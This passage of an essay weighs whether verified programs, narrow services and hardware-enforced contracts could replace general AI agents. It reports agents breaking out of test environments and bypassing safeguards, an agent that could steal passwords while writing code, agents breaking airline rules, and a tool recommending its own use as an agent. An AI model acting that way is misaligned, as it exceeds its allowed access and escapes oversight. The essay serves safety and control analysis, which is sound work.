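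## Whether verified programs would replace general agents

Even if AI can write verified programs for many useful tasks, people will be safer in the way Tegmark hopes only if they use those programs instead of general agents.

A company could have an AI agent run its payroll every month, or it could have an agent write a payroll program once and then run the program. The program applies the same rules every month. It does not learn from the data it processes, so it cannot acquire goals that its authors did not give it. An accountant or another company's AI can inspect it, other firms can reuse it, and it keeps working even if the agent's maker goes out of business.

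Most of these advantages come from using an ordinary program, whether or not anyone has verified it. The proof matters most when nobody trusts the author. A verified program can still be harmful, because somebody could specify and verify the controls of a weapon.

### The agent that writes the program

The best systems for writing programs and proofs in 2026 are general-purpose models working as agents, often in large teams. EasyProver, for example, used more than 300 helpers on its hardest proofs. The model behind it can also write letters, discuss history or look for security holes. So even if a payroll program replaces a payroll agent, a general agent probably still has to write the program.

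Using an agent to write software, instead of having it do the work itself, can still reduce the risk. An agent that runs the payroll for 10,000 companies needs access to their salary records and bank accounts. An agent that writes payroll software needs only a specification, some programming tools and invented test data, and it can work on a computer with no internet connection. But tax rules and customers' wishes change, so somebody would have to keep the agent available, and for popular software the agent might have to work continuously.

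While it works, the agent also runs commands, installs libraries and may search the web. A proof about the finished program does not cover these actions, so an agent could deliver a correct payroll program after stealing passwords from the computer it worked on. The British Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) reports that AI agents have recently broken out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards.

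Proponents can reasonably answer that a few laboratories are easier to secure than millions of workplaces. This is enough only if the laboratories' security holds against the strongest models and the specification rules out anything harmful an agent might hide in its code. Ammann expects AI agents to help greatly with formal verification without anyone having to trust them blindly, but adds that the amount of help depends on "how aligned and reliable these systems are".

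### Narrower synthesizers

Proponents could avoid general agents if narrow systems could do the same work. *Formal verification the ultimate fitness function* describes CryptOpt, which uses evolutionary search to find fast versions of cryptographic code. It makes small changes to a program and keeps the fastest versions. A checker then determines whether the new code always gives the same results as the original.

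No algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether the two do the same thing, but CryptOpt's developers designed its search for faster code and its checker together, so that the checker should never reject a valid result. They also verified the checker, so nobody has to trust the search. A single proof in Rocq covers every step from the mathematics to the processor's instructions. CryptOpt has set speed records for some cryptographic algorithms on particular hardware, but it needs a known calculation to start from and could not write a payroll program from a description of the tax rules.

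A neural network trained only to write code and proofs would be more flexible. The main difficulty has been a shortage of proofs to train it on. *Automated Proof Generation for Rust Code via Self-Evolution* presents SAFE, a system that generates its own training data. A model writes proofs, a verifier separates the correct from the incorrect, and the results help train a better model, which starts the next round. The shortage may now be easing, since Claude's proofs about open-source libraries alone total 180 million lines.

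However, a specialist might not understand the English descriptions that come with formal specifications, and GPT-5.5 wrote many more correct programs from English than from formal specifications. A specialist would also know little about taxes or file formats, and such knowledge can suggest the right algorithm. Galois also got more help from a general coding agent than from models trained to prove single theorems.

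General models have also improved so quickly that specialised models may not be worth building. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains why the agency stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for its verification tools. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, had come to expect general models to acquire many of the necessary abilities without ARIA's help.

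It may be more practical to limit what a general model can do than what it knows. In Bursuc's experiments, the model only filled gaps in a file, while a script ran the verifier and counted the attempts. Such a model needs no web access and cannot run commands. *DafnyProver* shows that a loop built around a verifier can still be effective. It repeatedly generates code, invariants and arguments that the program will stop, and it verified 92.7 percent of the programs in DafnyBench, a standard benchmark. On the hardest proofs, agents now search libraries, test ideas and call helpers, which the strictest version of this approach would prevent.

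### Turning a tool into an agent

The case for building tools instead of agents is older than modern language models. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, gave the example of Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the user the best one. Karnofsky contrasted two sets of instructions, which amount to this:

A tool and an agent both work out which action would best achieve a result, but the tool then explains its findings to the user, while the agent carries out the action.

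Google Maps has no score that rises if it tricks the user into taking a particular route. Karnofsky thought even a generally intelligent AI could work this way.

The two sets of instructions differ only in the last step. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds therefore calls tool AI "basically an unstable proposal". A user can ask a tool for the best action, have it write the answer as commands for a robot, and add a short loop:

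> repeat: tell the tool what has happened, ask for the best next action, carry it out

In the comments on Karnofsky's post, a system administrator described doing much the same. Once a program answered a question reliably, the administrator would let it act on the answers with as little human input as possible.

Running a tool in a loop produces a general agent only if the tool can choose the next action in almost any situation. A sorting program in a loop just keeps sorting, and a route planner just keeps choosing roads. Hatfield-Dodds's argument is therefore strong against chatbots but weak against narrow verified programs. It also applies to the 2023 plan for AGI made of verified programs, unless the specification limits what that AGI may help with.

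But narrow programs can also make a general agent more capable. An agent with a verified route planner, scheduler and library for bank transfers can do more than it could alone. To keep such programs out of general agents, people would have to stop connecting them to general models, which are already sold commercially.

Stuart Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* raises the possibility that a tool could recommend its own use as an agent. If someone asks it for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources available, those resources include the AI itself. The AI may be more capable than any employee, so the best plan may be to let it act. This could happen with a system that makes plans about the world, but not with a payroll program, which only calculates pay.

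### The competitive advantage of agents

Gwern Branwen's 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that competition would push people towards agents, and gives high-frequency trading as an example. If a person accounts for half the time a trading system takes to make a decision, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the system's speed, but a competitor that removes the person does not have this limit.

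People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", each player uses a chess program. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including clicking on the wrong square.

These examples count against tools that wait for a person's approval, but a verified program doesn't have to wait. People make their decisions when they write the specification, and the program can run at full speed, as a car's anti-lock brakes do. A verified trading program could be as fast as any agent while its rules suited the market. When the market changed, somebody would have to write new rules, and an agent that could revise its own strategy would have the advantage. So verified programs compete best where the same rules keep working for a long time.

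Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools because they can choose what to learn from. If researchers comparing several drugs give each one to the same number of patients, they waste effort on comparisons whose result is soon clear. In an adaptive trial, they assign more patients to the drugs whose effects are hardest to estimate, and can learn more from the same number of people. An AI can similarly choose its training data or decide which problems deserve more computation.

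Gwern adds that an agent can always behave like a tool by answering a question and doing nothing else. The best agent should therefore perform at least as well as the best tool, if it has enough data to learn when action is unhelpful. This comparison leaves out cost and safety, since an agent may be no better than a simple program at a task and still be more expensive and harder to control.

The argument from learning also applies more to discovering a method than to using it. Choosing its own experiments may help an AI find a faster sorting algorithm, but once somebody has written the algorithm down, an agent would probably just run the program. Gwern therefore gives a good reason to expect agents in research, but a weaker reason to expect them in products with a fixed method. Some tasks, such as negotiation, have no fixed method, because each offer can reveal something that calls for a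 new plan.

The If Anyone Builds It page *Aren't AIs just tools?* argues that training AI to be more effective tends to make it act more like an agent, even if its developers want a docile tool. A finished program avoids this problem because nobody is training it. But the page also explains that companies are building agents on purpose because customers want them. More verified programs would reduce that demand only for tasks the programs do well.

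### Services with limits

Drexler argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people could get the benefits of very advanced AI from a large collection of services, each delivering "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". A translation service, for instance, takes one text and returns another. It may need to know a great deal about psychology, history and engineering to translate well, but it does not need plans for the future. If its developers optimise it for quality and efficiency, it will use its computing power only for translation.

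Some of the services would develop new services. Drexler keeps this work separate from everyday use. The translation service would not retrain itself, so its developers could test a stable product thoroughly before releasing it. Tegmark proposes a similar separation, in which networks discover algorithms and ordinary programs run them.

Drexler's services can be neural networks, however, and limits on their tasks, resources and time would keep them narrow without any formal verification. A proof could help enforce those limits. For example, even if nobody can specify what makes a translation good, a proof could show that the software around a translation network opens no internet connections, stores nothing between requests and stops within ten seconds.

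Drexler also answers the argument from competition. In markets and battles, the need for speed may push people to let AI control tactics. But strategic decisions have higher stakes and usually allow more time, so leaders can compare the AI's suggestions and decide for themselves. Drexler concluded that general agents would offer no compelling value beyond what the services could. This is true only if a collection of services works about as well as a single agent that handles a whole project.

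In 2023 Drexler reviewed this theory in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*. Language models were general systems that could fill narrow roles, such as answering medical questions, and developers could make them cheaper and more reliable by specialising them. But the models were also evidence that general agents were easier to build than Drexler had thought. He still knew of no persuasive argument for building powerful unitary agents, yet wrote that their development "seems likely". Companies have since built highly capable agents, including those that now write verified programs.

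### Verified parts inside agents

Formal verification can also make agents more attractive. Banerjee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEVerA*, describe a system that writes AI agents and proves that they obey certain rules. Each agent is a program that calls a language model or another neural network at certain points. Verifying the network itself would be impractical, so SEVerA surrounds each call with a guard:

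1. A contract states what the result of the call must satisfy.
2. A checker compares the network's result with the contract. If the result fails, the network tries again with information about the error, up to a fixed number of times.
3. If every attempt fails, a verified fallback program supplies a result that meets the contract.

In one example, a language model adds loop invariants to a Dafny program. The contract requires the result to be valid Dafny and to differ from the original only in its annotations. This prevents the model from changing the program into one that is easier to verify. The fallback returns the original program, which may not help the user but meets the contract.

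The guard never passes on a result that breaks the contract, so a proof about the agent can rely on the contract whatever the network's weights are. Banerjee and colleagues also show this with a search for a formula that fits noisy measurements. The user already knows that the formula must satisfy these conditions for every x that is not negative:

> f(x) ≥ x^0.8 when x ≤ 1
> f(x) ≥ √x when x ≥ 1

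SEVerA first considers ax + b, where neural networks choose a and b between 0 and 1. The verifier rejects this, because the networks could choose 0 for both, and the result would then be too small. The next candidate is:

> f(x) = a × x^d, with a between 1 and 1.5 and d between 0.5 and 0.8

If x is between 0 and 1, a smaller exponent gives a larger result, so x^d is at least x^0.8. If x is greater than 1, a larger exponent gives a larger result, so x^d is at least x^0.5, the square root. Multiplying by a never makes the result smaller, so the formula meets both conditions for every permitted a and d, and training can adjust the networks without invalidating the proof. Training produced a = 1.11 and d = 0.503, very close to the true formula, √(1.23x).

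The same method works for an agent that serves an airline's customers. Before the agent changes a booking or pays a refund, a checker compares the action with the airline's rules. Banerjee and colleagues report that agents without such constraints break such rules in 68 to 76 percent of interactions. SEVerA's agent never broke them. It used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and completed 52.6 percent of its tasks, more than an earlier constrained agent that used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

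The agent still failed nearly half its tasks. A proof that it obeys the rules does not show that it is competent, since an agent that always used the fallback would obey them too. The proof also holds only if the checker applies the rules correctly. It covers only the agent's actions in the booking system, so the agent could still give a customer bad advice.

An airline has more reason to use an agent if it can prove that the agent never pays a forbidden refund. Verification may therefore increase the use of agents. Ammann similarly hopes for guarantees that would let AI work in areas where people now have to oversee every step.

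Supporters of narrow AI could use the same guards to restrict a general model. If the contract permits only five kinds of change to a booking, the agent can do little else. But this works only if every action passes through the guard and people can list the acceptable ones. An airline can do this because its booking system accepts only certain commands. Restricting an agent that browses the web and writes its own software would be much harder. The simplest safe rule, as von Hippel noted about sandboxes, would forbid web access, but that would make the agent much less useful.

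### Enforcement through hardware

No general rule requires AI developers to deploy only verified programs. Britain lacks even much weaker requirements. The government's AI Security Institute cannot compel companies to share their models for testing, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026).

Tegmark and Omohundro want to build the obligation into hardware. They compare it to drug regulation, under which a company must convince government experts that a drug is safe before selling it. An AI developer would instead have to supply a proof, which the hardware would check automatically.

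The hardware would enforce what Tegmark and Omohundro call provable contracts, formal rules that a secure device checks before it allows an action. For an AI chip, one rule might be that programs may send data only to approved addresses. The manufacturer would put the rule and a proof checker into a tamper-resistant part of the chip. The chip would then run only programs that come with a valid proof that they obey the rule.

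Another formal rule would control changes to the first one, for example by setting the vote needed to approve an update. The authorities would not have to find and punish people who ran forbidden programs, because those programs would never start.

The rule would work only if it covered nearly all powerful chips, including those already sold, and if every country that makes or uses them in large numbers cooperated. Tegmark and Omohundro rank AI chips, the factories that make them, and their supply chains as the next priority after nuclear weapons and biological laboratories. Few companies can make the most advanced chips, so controlling the chips is more realistic than supervising everyone who writes software.

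But laboratories need the same chips to train and run the neural networks that write verified programs. If the chips blocked every unverifiable network, the plan would fail at its first step. The rule would need an exception for research, but a chip cannot detect from a calculation alone whether the answer will go to a researcher or to a customer.

Digital permits could help, because a provable contract can also require a valid signature. A regulator could sign permits for particular laboratories and inspect how they use their chips. People would then rely on the regulator's judgement as well as on proofs.

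### ARIA's change of aim

In 2024, ARIA planned to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries with mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would help build a consensus on a related rule, under which powerful AI would operate only through a "gatekeeper", a system that verifies the AI's output before anyone uses it. By May 2026, Ammann considered timely international agreement on such a system less likely, and ARIA had turned to making society more resilient.

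This is one agency's judgement and does not show that agreement is impossible. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that governments already require approval for medicines. However, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists access to models, independent verification of safety claims and the power to stop AI systems among the gaps in British regulation. The government would need similar powers to enforce a gatekeeper.

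Verified programs have a different role in ARIA's new plan. ARIA gives the example of a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. Connections that once used dedicated wires now often run over the internet, and AI is enabling more people to attack them. A verified firewall could block such attacks without an agreement to limit general agents, but operators would have to install it before an attack and leave no unprotected route around it.
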